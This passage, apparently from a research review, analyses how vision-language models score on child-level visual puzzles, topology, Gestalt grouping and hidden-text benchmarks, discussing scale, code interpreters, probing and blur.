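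The percentages are especially unlikely to carry over, because improvement changes which errors remain. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 80 are utilisation failures and 20 are representation failures. If better training removes 70 of the utilisation failures, representation failures make up two thirds of the remaining 30 errors. The newer of Veikherman and colleagues' two models had the lower share of utilisation failures, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

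Some 2026 models score near-perfectly on BlindTest, which fits the view that the visual features already contained the information needed to read the drawings and that language models had to learn to use it. It is less clear whether the features contain enough information to read hidden text, because the evidence for one letter is spread over many visual tokens. Answering that question requires probes trained on hidden letters.

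## Tests from early childhood and the effect of scale, 2026

The best models had nearly solved BlindTest by early 2026, but they still did badly on puzzles made for children. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 such puzzles of 22 types. In one, the solver must find the drawing of a tiger that differs from the other 48. In others, the solver must pick a penguin's shadow from six options or follow tangled lines from animals to their habitats.

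The researchers started from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They chose about 100 example pictures, searched the internet for similar ones, and discarded any that required much reading or cultural knowledge. Two experts had to agree on every answer. Sixteen adults with at least a bachelor's degree took the full test and averaged 94.1%.

| Kind of puzzle | Questions | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-235B | Claude Opus 4.5 |
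|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling fine details apart | 163 | 92.3% | 53.7% | 27.3% | 23.3% | 14.3% |
| Following lines and paths | 83 | 94.6% | 43.4% | 34.9% | 16.9% | 13.7% |
| Judging 3D structure | 91 | 94.7% | 46.2% | 35.2% | 20.9% | 12.8% |
| Finding the rule in a pattern | 51 | 97.8% | 53.9% | 54.9% | 29.4% | 17.0% |
| All | 388 | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 22.2% | 14.2% |

(Chen and colleagues' own summary appears to swap Gemini's scores for fine details and 3D structure. The table uses the values that follow from its scores on the individual types.)

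### How well children do

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports average scores of about 40% for three-year-olds, 65% for six-year-olds and 88% for twelve-year-olds. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 45% and GPT-5.2 about 20%.

These results don't support the abstract's claim that even three-year-olds solve such tasks "effortlessly", since the three-year-olds got more than half of them wrong. Gemini's lead over them is only one question out of 20. The children had a 45-minute class period, so the test doesn't measure what people see at a glance. The adults' score of 94.1% on the full test is the more reliable comparison.

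A similar test, *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives a very different impression of six-year-olds. It has 50 multiple-choice questions for each of ten tasks, including reading clocks, assembling jigsaws and finding shapes hidden among crossing lines. Three children aged six or seven averaged 95.32%, compared with 67.33% for GPT-5 and 65.51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three children are too few to represent an age group, and the two sets of puzzles clearly differ in difficulty, so a claim that a model sees "worse than a six-year-old" means little unless it names the test.

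### Tracing lines and counting blocks

Adults got every question right on two of BabyVision's question types: following curves through crossings, called "Lines Observation", and counting the blocks in a drawing of a 3D stack. On Lines Observation, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3%, GPT-5.2 55.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 0%. Gemini and GPT-5.2 scored much lower on block counting, at 20.5% and 15.9%, while Claude scored 9.1%.

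Chen and colleagues suggest that counting blocks is harder because some are hidden, so the solver has to keep a 3D model of the stack in mind. But Gemini's 83.3% does not show that it could trace lines in general. Judging by the scores, the line-tracing type has only nine pictures. On 19 other pictures, which ask what each line in a tangle connects to, Gemini scored 13.2%, well below GPT-5.2's 31.6%.

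### What is lost in words

The researchers attribute most of these failures to what they call a verbalization bottleneck. They argue that a model turns a picture into something like language before it reasons, which preserves "a red car on a road" but loses the exact curve of an edge or the position of a crossing.

One example is a puzzle in which three tangled lines lead from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described one route in words, saying that the line curves down, forms the outermost path on the left, runs along the bottom and goes up to the green bin. The correct bin was blue. Gemini had switched lines at a crossing, where a phrase such as "continues down" can fit both lines equally well. A person can follow the line with their eyes or a finger.

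This explanation resembles Budny and colleagues' argument that written reasoning helps only with things a model can refer to in words. Chen and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they based it mainly on Gemini's explanations of its mistakes, which may not reveal what happened inside the model. The error could also have begun earlier, if the vision encoder did not distinguish the two lines.

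To see whether models would do better without having to answer in words, the researchers adapted 280 of the questions for image generators, which had to draw the solution on the picture. The best of the three generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3%. None of them solved a maze or correctly traced a line through a tangle. Drawing the answer was therefore not enough, although the generators were different models from the ones that answered in text, and a maze counted as solved only if the route exactly matched the reference solution.

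### Scores rise, with and without programs

Alibaba (2026) launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026. According to the release notes, reproduced in Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026), the model scored 82.0% on BabyVision, 32 points above the best score in January. The notes also list a second score for each model when it could use a code interpreter to write and run programs while working on a question. The figures for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B come from Qwen's page for that model.

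| Model | BabyVision, no code interpreter | BabyVision, with code interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.0% | 91.3% |

Claude Fable 5 scored far below Qwen3.8-Max without the code interpreter, but almost the same with it. A program can enlarge part of a picture, compare two drawings pixel by pixel or follow a line by its colour, so the model relies less on its own visual features. The scores with programs come close to the adults' 94.1%, but they measure how well a model can investigate a picture rather than whether it sees the answer. That ability may be what matters to someone using a model. Meta's product page *Muse Spark 1.3* describes that model's visual reasoning as running through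 "a real execution environment".

Simpler tools help with some puzzles much more than others. *VISTA* (2026) lets a model choose regions of a picture to inspect and individual pixels to read. *ResVision* (2026) changes how software resizes the picture and lets the model inspect parts of it without losing their context. *ResVision* raised average accuracy on fine details across four models from 42.33% to 78.12%, which suggests that many of the models' errors came from detail that never reached them in usable form. The verbalization bottleneck alone would not explain such a large gain.

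On following lines and paths, however, *ResVision* raised accuracy only from 39.96% to 50.70%, and *VISTA* only to 41.87%. Enlarging a crossing shows it more clearly, but the model still has to keep track of which line it was following. Full programs seem to do better. Qwen3.8-Max with a code interpreter scored 91.3% overall, which would require at least about 59% on these puzzles even if it had answered every other question correctly.

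### More parameters

When people say that scale will solve problems like these, they may mean more parameters, more reasoning before each answer, a newer generation of models or more training on similar tasks. A new release usually changes several of these at once.

The number of parameters is easiest to study within one family. Chen and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3-VL, all in the version that reasons before answering:

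| Kind of puzzle | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion | 235 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling fine details apart | 12.1% | 12.7% | 21.1% | 23.3% |
| Following lines and paths | 14.9% | 10.8% | 8.8% | 16.9% |
| Judging 3D structure | 19.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% | 20.9% |
| Finding the rule in a pattern | 14.4% | 15.0% | 27.5% | 29.4% |
| All | 14.6% | 13.1% | 17.4% | 22.2% |

The smallest model beat the next size up by only about six questions out of 388, too few to matter. The effect of size varied by kind of puzzle. Larger models were roughly twice as good at fine details and patterns. On lines and 3D structure, accuracy fell as models grew to 32 billion parameters, and the largest model was only about two points better than the smallest. On the 20 mazes, the smallest model scored 28.3% and the largest 11.7%.

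Wang and colleagues report a "Scaling Law Paradox" on KidVis, where Qwen3-VL scored 34.31% with 4 billion parameters, 38.58% with 8 billion and 36.27% with 30 billion. The drop from 8 to 30 billion is weak evidence that scale hurts performance, because it amounts to about 12 questions out of 500, and the version of the 30-billion model that other researchers list uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, fewer than the 8-billion model. Still, none of the model families in the study gained much from size. LLaVA-NeXT rose from 23.78% with 8 billion parameters to 29.78% with 110 billion.

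A third test includes both image questions and text-only questions. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students on a graduate AI course in October 2025 for questions that seemed easy for people but that the leading chatbots got wrong. They kept 235, of which about 43 are about a picture and require a text answer. They did not measure how well people answer the questions.

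| Qwen3.5 model | Text questions, average | Image questions, average | Image questions, at least one of four attempts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | 63.9% | 47.1% | 69.8% |
| 122 billion | 63.9% | 48.8% | 62.8% |
| 397 billion | 71.1% | 48.3% | 58.1% |

The largest model was better on text, but all three were about equally accurate on images. The last column gives pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct. Pass@4 fell as model size increased, so the smallest model's correct answers were spread over more questions, while the largest model tended to get the same ones right each time. The drop is only about five of the 43 questions.

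Santelmo and colleagues also found cases where a larger model was clearly worse. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 10 to 14 points below the 35-billion-parameter one on several kinds of abstract reasoning, such as logic and arithmetic. However, the smaller model also wrote almost twice as much on the image questions, so comparisons between model sizes can partly reflect differences in how long the models reason. Larger models did better in some families. For example, accuracy on image questions rose from 18.0% for the smallest Gemma 4 model to 40.7% for the 26-billion-parameter one.

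Size also helped in the newest Qwen generation. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time, according to Qwen. It beat the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 by 16.3 points on BabyVision, and by 5.7 points with a code interpreter. Size may therefore matter more once a model family can do these tasks at all, though the two models may have been trained differently.

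### More reasoning, newer models and more practice

Reasoning before answering made a small difference on BabyVision. The largest Qwen3-VL scored 22.2% in its reasoning version and 19.5% in the version that answers more directly. Nearly all of the gain came from fine details, where accuracy rose from 16.4% to 23.3%. There was no gain on patterns, and on counting blocks the reasoning version scored 10.6%, half the other version's 21.2%. That difference is only two or three pictures out of 22, but there is no sign here that reasoning in words helps a model picture hidden blocks. The two versions also had different training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning length.

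Newer generations made a much larger difference. Qwen3.6-27B scored 28.9% on BabyVision and Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7%, with the same number of parameters and no code interpreter. OpenAI's score rose from 34.4% for GPT-5.2 to 65.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's models improved later. Qwen reports 12.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, slightly less than Opus 4.5 had scored in Chen and colleagues' test. Opus 4.8 then scored 28.4% and Fable 5 scored 42.5%.

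Santelmo and colleagues saw large gains on image questions too, from 36.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 66.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 37.8% for GPT-5 to 58.7% for GPT-5.5. These gains probably overstate how much the models improved. The students picked questions because chatbots of late 2025 got them wrong, which guaranteed low scores for models of that time. A new model that was no better overall but made different mistakes would also have scored higher. Even with these gains, the best score on counting things in pictures was only 57.14%.

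Developers may change the training data, the design and the amount of reasoning together in a newer generation of models, so comparing generations does not show which change caused a difference in scores. Chen and colleagues directly tested one possible cause, practice on similar puzzles. They collected 1,400 more puzzles in the same way and used them to train the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to answer and receives a reward when it is right.

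After training on 1,400 puzzles, the model's BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, or about 19 more questions. It improved most at completing flat patterns, from 23.3% to 45.0%. Its score on lines and paths barely changed, going from 10.8% to 9.6%. The researchers argue that this kind of training encourages longer reasoning in words, which is little use for following a line. The training set was also small, and its puzzles were easier for the model, which could already solve 34.2% of them before training. The experiment can't show how much a large company could gain with far more examples.

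### Better perception or better practice

BabyVision has been public since January 2026, and its pictures came from internet searches, so some of the puzzles may have been in models' training data even before that. As with BlindTest, developers can also generate similar puzzles to train on, but they don't state on any of the release pages whether they did.

Qwen's newer model evidently learned something that helped it much more on BabyVision than on other visual tests. Between Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, the BabyVision score rose by 36.8 points. The score on RealWorldQA, which uses everyday photographs, rose only from 84.1% to 85.9%, and the score on ERQA, which tests the visual reasoning a robot needs, rose from 62.5% to 65.5%. RealWorldQA had little room for improvement, but ERQA had plenty, so better vision in general should have raised the ERQA score more.

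*Vero* (2026) found that training on one category of visual task did not reliably improve performance on others, as one would expect if the gains came from practice. Models may also have learned to reason better about what they already saw. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning mainly improved models' reasoning and its connection to visual evidence, and warned that a higher score on a visual test does not by itself show better vision.

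Tests that try to measure perception separately are a useful check. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionBench*, designed one for what they call atomic visual perception, meaning the most basic visual abilities, because broader tests often fail to isolate it. Qwen's release notes list scores on this test and on VLMBias, the test with five-legged animals and altered logos:

| Model | BabyVision, no code interpreter | PerceptionBench | VLMBias |
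|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.4% | 47.2% | 43.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9% | 56.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 51.1% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.5% | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.0% | 63.5% | 88.3% |

Qwen3.7-Plus is the clearest example of how a BabyVision score can be a misleading guide to performance on other tests. It scored nearly nine points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on BabyVision, but five points lower on PerceptionBench and only half as high on VLMBias. Claude Fable 5 scored 22 points lower than Qwen3.7-Plus on BabyVision, but higher on both of the other tests.

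Qwen3.8-Max, by contrast, had the highest score in all three columns, which is hard to explain by practice on BabyVision's puzzles alone. But its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol shrank from 16.5 points on BabyVision to 3.8 on PerceptionBench, so some of its advantage is probably specific to BabyVision. VLMBias is also public, and its pictures are no harder to imitate than mazes, so practice on similar pictures could have raised that score too.

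## Grouping parts into wholes, late 2025 to 2026

BabyVision mixes different kinds of puzzles, so a low score does not show which ability a model lacks. From November 2025, several groups tested one ability more directly: joining parts into a whole. Most recent models name black silhouettes more accurately than people who see them briefly, but the best model score for recognizing animals formed by the layout of a scene is about 5%.

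### Properties that no single patch shows

Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025) argued in *TopoPerception* that most tests of global perception let models use local shortcuts. For example, a model can tell a circle from a square by checking whether a small piece of the edge is curved or straight. The researchers therefore used topological properties, which survive stretching and bending, such as whether a figure is in one piece, how many holes it has, and what lies inside what.

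An aerial photograph might show a garden full of winding hedges with many dead ends, where the hedges are either all joined or form two separate groups. A viewer can't tell which from any small piece of the photograph, because both kinds of garden have plenty of hedge stretches, corners and dead ends. To find out whether hedges in two distant parts of the garden are connected, the viewer has to follow one across the picture.

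Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a simple network cannot decide whether a figure is in one piece by taking a weighted sum over small groups of pixels, because the groups have to grow with the picture. The only topological fact such a sum can provide is the number of pieces minus the number of holes. This number is 1 for both a solid disc (1 − 0) and a solid disc beside a ring (2 − 1), so it does not show which figure is in one piece. The proof does not apply to modern networks, which have many layers and can combine distant patches, but they still have to learn to combine them.

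Zhou and colleagues built their pictures from random branching networks on a grid, in three topological classes. Every picture came with the same question and the same five options, three of which matched the classes and two of which were never correct. A model guessing among all five would score 20%, and one that always chose the same one of the three matching options would score 33.3%. No model scored above 33.3% on the 300 easiest pictures.

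| Model | Accuracy | Implied share of answers that were possible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.00% | 66% |
| o4-mini | 19.67% | 59% |
| o3 | 12.00% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.00% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.33% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.33% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.67% | 92% |

Within each company's models, the larger or more capable ones scored lower. Zhou and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning in language may interfere with a weak visual signal. But they also found that each model chose its answers in nearly the same proportions whatever the picture showed. If the picture has no influence, a model's accuracy is a third of the share of its answers that go to the three options that can be correct. The last column uses this rule to work backward from accuracy. o3 scored lowest because it kept choosing an option that was never correct. The ranking therefore reflects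 the models' preferences for certain letters and cannot show that larger models are worse at perception.

The test has no human score either. The researchers cite Lin Chen's theory that human vision detects topological properties first, starting with whether an object has a hole. *The many facets of shape* notes that Chen never used an objective measure of how much a shape had changed when comparing topological changes with other kinds. Even if the theory is right, seeing a hole in a disc is much easier than checking whether a branching network is in one piece. Minsky and Papert put an example of that problem on the cover of their book because people find it hard too.

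The pictures were also only 29 pixels across. Each visual token in the Claude models covers 28 by 28 pixels, so the models received each picture in at most four tokens unless software enlarged it first. The result is good evidence that these models could not use the pictures at all, but it is weak evidence of how they would handle larger ones.

### Right answers and human-like errors

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, avoided the problem of missing human scores by building tests from published experiments on people. They tested 45 models: 15 vision encoders, seven small open vision-language models and 23 commercial ones.

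| Task | Pictures | Human reference | Best vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a black silhouette (16 options) | 80 | 71.9% correct | 85.1% correct |
| Pick the odd colour out of three | 120 | People's usual choice | 76.7% match |
| Pick the odd object out of three | 500 | People's usual choice | 56.2% match |
| Count the coloured groups in a scatterplot | 40 | Known limit of 6 to 12 groups | 75.0% correct |

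Models that did well on one task did not reliably do well on another, and the correlations between their rankings on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. On the odd-object task, the best model scored 56.2%, well below the 86.3% rate at which people's usual choice stayed the same when researchers asked again. A model that always chose the same position would have scored 39%.

The most surprising result was on the silhouettes, where 34 of the 45 models beat the human average. That average came from the ten people in Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 experiments, who saw each picture only briefly. The margins of error are also wide because there were only 80 pictures, and only about a dozen of the 34 models were clearly ahead.

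Athreya and Malladi then asked whether the models made mistakes on the same pictures as people. They used error consistency, which compares how often a model and a person agree with how often they would agree by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A model and people count as agreeing on a picture if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Suppose the model is right on 90% of pictures and people on 80%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so they would agree on 74% by chance. If they actually agree on 82%, error consistency is (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31. Out of 100 pictures, the model gets ten wrong, and people also get six of those wrong, compared with two by chance.

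A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Pairs of the ten human observers averaged 0.489, ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. Only four of the 34 models that beat human accuracy also reached the 0.489 average, and they are the first four in the table below.

| | Accuracy on silhouettes | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
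| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.478 |
| SigLIP (encoder only) | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that error consistency depends on accuracy, although Athreya and Malladi treat the two as independent. In the example above, the match is closest if all ten of the model's errors fall among the people's 20. Agreement is then 90%, but error consistency is only 0.62. If the model made no errors, error consistency would be 0, however people did. A model can therefore seem less human simply because it is more accurate. This cannot fully explain the silhouette results, because GPT-5.4-Pro had the highest accuracy of all and still reached the human average for error consistency.

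The figure of four is also uncertain. Klein and colleagues calculated that even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval for error consistency can be about 0.2 wide. The difference between GPT-5.4-Pro's 0.493 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.478, measured on 80 pictures, is far too small to matter. The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 is large enough to be interesting, but confirming it would require more pictures.

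Some of the difference between human and model errors may come from the viewing conditions. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred pictures before giving them to a large CLIP model. The model's error consistency with people across 17 sets of altered pictures rose from 0.28 to 0.37, though too much blur lowered it again. Shrinking the pictures to 64 pixels and enlarging them again instead raised it to 0.35. The researchers explain that human vision loses much of the fine detail when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds, while the model receives all of it.

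### Four kinds of perceptual whole

A silhouette already has a complete outline, so a model doesn't have to find the parts or fill in gaps, as it did in the triangle tests of closure in older classifiers. *GestaltBench* (2026), the source of the park-bench picture, removes that help. Its 2,813 test pictures fall into 12 types, which Pu and colleagues group under four terms from Gestalt psychology:

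- Reification means perceiving a form that is partly missing. In one type, something covers strokes of Chinese characters, and the reader has to complete them. In others, an artist has fused the four characters of an idiom into one.
- Emergence means that a whole appears from elements that reveal little individually. Examples are a cow drawn with typed characters, and the phrase "break the ice" with "break" as solid text and "the ice" as its shadow.
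- Invariance means recognising something after its appearance changes, such as a sentence in mirror writing or a famous person in an abstract portrait.
- Multistability means that a picture supports two readings. The white ornaments on the park bench are one reading, and the word "Faith" is the other. Other pictures hide an animal in the layout of a harbour or a snowy mountain.

Pu and colleagues told the models how each type of picture was made and asked them to name the hidden word, animal or person. Models received credit only for the complete answer. The eleven models averaged 18.68%, and the best, GLM-5V-Turbo, scored 29.69%. People averaged 66.43%. As a check, the researchers also tested the models on 800 ordinary photographs of animals, and the models averaged 78.39%.

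| Kind of picture | Average of eleven models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reification | 10.0% | 56.2% |
| Emergence | 36.3% | 70.7% |
| Invariance | 16.2% | 47.1% |
| Multistability | 5.6% | 83.8% |

The multistability pictures are the best example of a task that is easy for people and hard for models, because people found them easiest and the models did worst on them. Many of the other pictures were not trivial for people, who scored 66.43% overall. Of the 120 pictures that the seven participants saw, only 80 were answered correctly by most participants, and 13 were answered correctly by nobody who tried them, even though the researchers had already discarded pictures that they judged unrecognisable.

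Some low scores may also have causes other than difficulty with grouping. No model identified more than 7.93% of the abstract portraits, but companies often train models not to name real people from their faces.

The overall average also obscures large strengths, as the best model beat people's average score on four of the 12 types. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 read all 107 English sentences in mirror writing but none of the 107 Chinese phrases. GLM-5V-Turbo read 67 of the Chinese phrases. A general ability to reverse a picture mentally should have helped with both scripts, so these results probably reflect experience with particular kinds of text more than such an ability.

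Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.1 averaged 22.25% and the later GPT-5.5 only 15.57%, mainly because the score on animals made of typed characters fell from 44.55% to 0.93%. The average for Google's Gemini Flash rose from 19.00% in version 2.5 to 21.93% in version 3.5, with large gains on some types and large losses on others. Pu and colleagues gave each model one attempt, no tools and at most 1,024 response tokens. That limit might have affected models that normally reason at length, though GPT-5.5 did as well as the others on the ordinary photographs.

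### Which side of an edge is the object

To see a shape, a viewer has to decide which side of an edge belongs to the object and which is background, which psychologists call figure-ground organisation. People tend to see convex regions, which bulge outwards, as objects. Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, looked for the same preference inside BEiT, a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden patches of images.

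Researchers generated 10,000 pictures of a dart, a four-sided shape like an arrowhead with a notch in its back. They masked the notch and had BEiT fill it in. White patches would preserve the concave dart, and black patches would turn it into a convex triangle. BEiT usually favoured the triangle.

Arnold and Gröbner traced this choice by measuring how strongly each component of the network shifted the prediction towards black patches rather than white ones. The two were almost balanced through the early and middle layers, and a clear preference for the triangle appeared only at the end. But one of the first layer's attention heads, the units in each layer that mix information between patches, had already shifted the prediction slightly towards the triangle. When the researchers reduced this head's output to 0.3 of its normal strength, BEiT began to favour the notch.

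Changing one head changed the outcome, which is stronger evidence of the head's role than a correlation would be. Whether the head represents a preference for convex shapes is less clear. The masked notch borders the black dart on two of its three sides, so a tendency to copy nearby patches would also fill it with black. The experiment covers one network and one synthetic shape.

Such a preference also does not make a network good at recognising shapes. In Athreya and Malladi's test, a version of BEiT correctly named only 36.2% of the silhouettes and had the lowest error consistency of the 45 models. They tested encoders by attaching a simple classifier, which may not have suited BEiT's features, but other encoders did far better with the same method.

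### Why outlines are easier than scattered parts

In a black silhouette, everything black is the object, so a model does not have to separate the object from the background. The outline is continuous, and a short piece of it, such as a bird's beak or a bicycle's handlebars, may be enough to identify the object. A model can therefore name many silhouettes without assembling separate parts.

Gaps in the outline make the task harder, but the best models can still do it. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, replaced the outlines of everyday objects with dots or short line segments and tested 50 people and 1,038 image models. With only 35% of the fragments, people were still right about half the time, compared with 8.33% for guessing. Most models did little better than guessing, but GPT-4o scored nearly as well as people. The amount of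 training data explained much of the variation between models (a correlation of 0.81), and the type of network mattered less.

Both people and models did better with line segments than with dots, because a segment shows which way the outline runs. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that networks may learn to join contours from large amounts of data, without a built-in mechanism for doing so.

If models can handle incomplete outlines, something else must explain their failures on *GestaltBench*. Comparing three of its picture types, which hide animals in different ways, suggests an explanation.

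| What forms the animal | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5V-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse black and white patches | 71.43% | 83.01% | 72.88% | 88.24% |
| Typed characters | 68.57% | 47.35% | 0.93% | 0.00% |
| Objects and surfaces in a scene | 80.00% | 1.56% | 1.39% | 2.95% |

People did about equally well on all three, but the models did well only when the pieces had no meaning of their own. With black patches, the animal is the only thing to recognise. Typed characters are themselves recognisable as letters or symbols, just as the boats and houses in IllusionBench's scenes are recognisable as objects.

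The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because Pu and colleagues made both types of picture from the same collection of animal photographs. They suggest that the black-and-white version removes distracting texture and keeps the animal's shape, whereas the typed version shows the shape only through the density of its characters. They kept fewer than half of the pictures of each type, so the two sets do not show exactly the same animals, but that difference could hardly explain a drop from 88.24% to zero.

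Models sometimes grouped the parts into the wrong whole instead of failing to group them. GLM-5V-Turbo, for example, described a cow made of typed characters as a portrait of a person with shoulder-length hair. With the animals hidden in scenes, the usual error was to describe the scene correctly and nothing else, as with the park bench.

The pieces differ in size and sharpness as well as in meaning, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these properties. Typed characters and the objects in a scene also contain much more fine detail than plain black patches, and blurring would remove that detail. An experiment would have to change one property at a time to show which matters most.

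## Why hidden text is missed and how a model learned to read it, October 2026

To find out why models miss hidden text, Peng and colleagues tried to vary fine detail, contrast and the number of visual tokens separately. They then trained a model to read hidden text from the original picture alone.

### Scores on real images

Their main test, SquintBench, contains 1,076 images from a content-moderation system, where overlooked text is a practical problem. Most are profile photos, and 1,035 of them mix Chinese characters with Latin letters. People and models had to transcribe all the text. ANLS compares each answer with the correct string:

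score = 100 × (1 − edits needed / length of the longer string)

An answer scores zero if correcting it would require edits to at least half of the longer string. Misreading "hardware" as "handware" scores 87.5 because one of the eight characters is wrong.

| | Original image | One-eighth scale | 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.50 | 38.22 | 68.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.44 | 34.37 | 66.88 |
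| Claude Opus 5 | 22.26 | 22.41 | 11.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.15 | 27.90 | 44.91 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.33 | 8.13 | 6.26 |

The smallest model scored highest on the originals, so larger size did not solve the problem. But the ranking partly reflects which scripts the models read well. On the mixed-script images, Qwen3.5-9B and Claude Opus 5 scored almost the same on Latin letters (33.49 and 33.48), and Qwen led only on Chinese characters (24.27 versus 14.28).

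GPT-6 Astra's score of 8.33 probably makes its vision look worse than it is. It scored zero on 947 of the original images, and for 561 of those it replied that it couldn't read the text or view the image. Claude and Gemini never replied like that to the originals. When they failed, they either returned an empty answer or transcribed something wrong. On the 515 images where GPT-6 Astra gave any other kind of answer, its average works out at about 17, close to Gemini's, though those images may have been easier.

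### What the vision encoder detects

In the earlier experiments on discs and crossing lines, linear probes could almost always recover the answer from the encoder's features, but the result was different for hidden letters.

Peng and colleagues probed Qwen3.5-9B with pictures they had generated, so that they knew exactly where each letter was. For the first test they made 500 pairs of scenes, one with hidden text and one without. They ran both scenes through the same hiding tool, giving it an all-black image when there was no text to hide. When they didn't run the text-free scenes through the tool, the probes did slightly better, apparently by detecting traces the tool left in the other scenes.

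The researchers measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a picture with the feature than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. At five depths of the encoder, probes for whether a scene contained hidden text had AUCs between 0.956 and 0.981. With shuffled labels, the AUC fell to about 0.5.

Identifying the hidden characters was much harder. The second test used ten Chinese characters and ten Latin letters, hidden two or three at a time. The best AUC was 0.718 for Chinese and 0.612 for Latin. The encoder's features therefore showed that the scene contained writing but only weakly indicated which characters.

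These probes used an average over all the patches, which mixes a few strokes with a lot of scenery. Peng and colleagues also tried averaging fewer patches. At the 18th layer, patches exactly on the strokes gave an AUC of 0.774. The same number of random patches from the area around the text gave 0.684, and patches in the shape of the strokes but shifted to another position gave 0.649. Choosing patches from the right area therefore helped, and following the strokes within it helped more. Even so, 0.774 is far below the near-perfect scores of the probes for discs and lines.

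Qwen keeps the information when it merges its patches two by two into visual tokens. That step changed the AUC by at most 0.018.

### Blurring without changing the number of tokens

Peng and colleagues next tested whether shrinking a picture helps by removing texture or by reducing the number of tokens, again with Qwen3.5-9B on SquintBench. They blurred pictures at full size to remove texture without changing the number of tokens. To reduce the number of tokens, they pooled the original view down to 64 tokens.

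| | Full number of tokens (median 400) | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No added blur | 26.4 | 29.2 |
| Blurred | 39.3 | 67.0 |

Reducing the number of tokens alone added less than three points. Blurring helped whether or not the number of tokens was reduced, so fine texture must be a large part of the problem.

But blurring added about 13 points with the full number of tokens and 38 points with 64 tokens. The stronger blur in the 64-token test may explain some of the difference, although no blur the researchers tried at full size added more than 14.4 points. Blurring and reducing the number of tokens may work best together, perhaps because a letter is easier to assemble from fewer tokens once the texture is gone. Pooling also removes some fine detail by itself, so the researchers could not rule out an effect of token count.

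The two shrunken copies in the first table, one at one-eighth size and one at 40 by 40 pixels, both reach Qwen's encoder at about 256 by 256 pixels and fill 64 tokens, because Qwen's software enlarges small pictures. They differ mainly in how much detail they have lost. Qwen3.5-9B scored 38.22 on the one-eighth copy and 68.60 on the 40-by-40 copy. The extra blur did not help Claude, whose score halved at 40 by 40 pixels. If Claude's software does not enlarge small pictures, that copy would fill only about four of its visual tokens.

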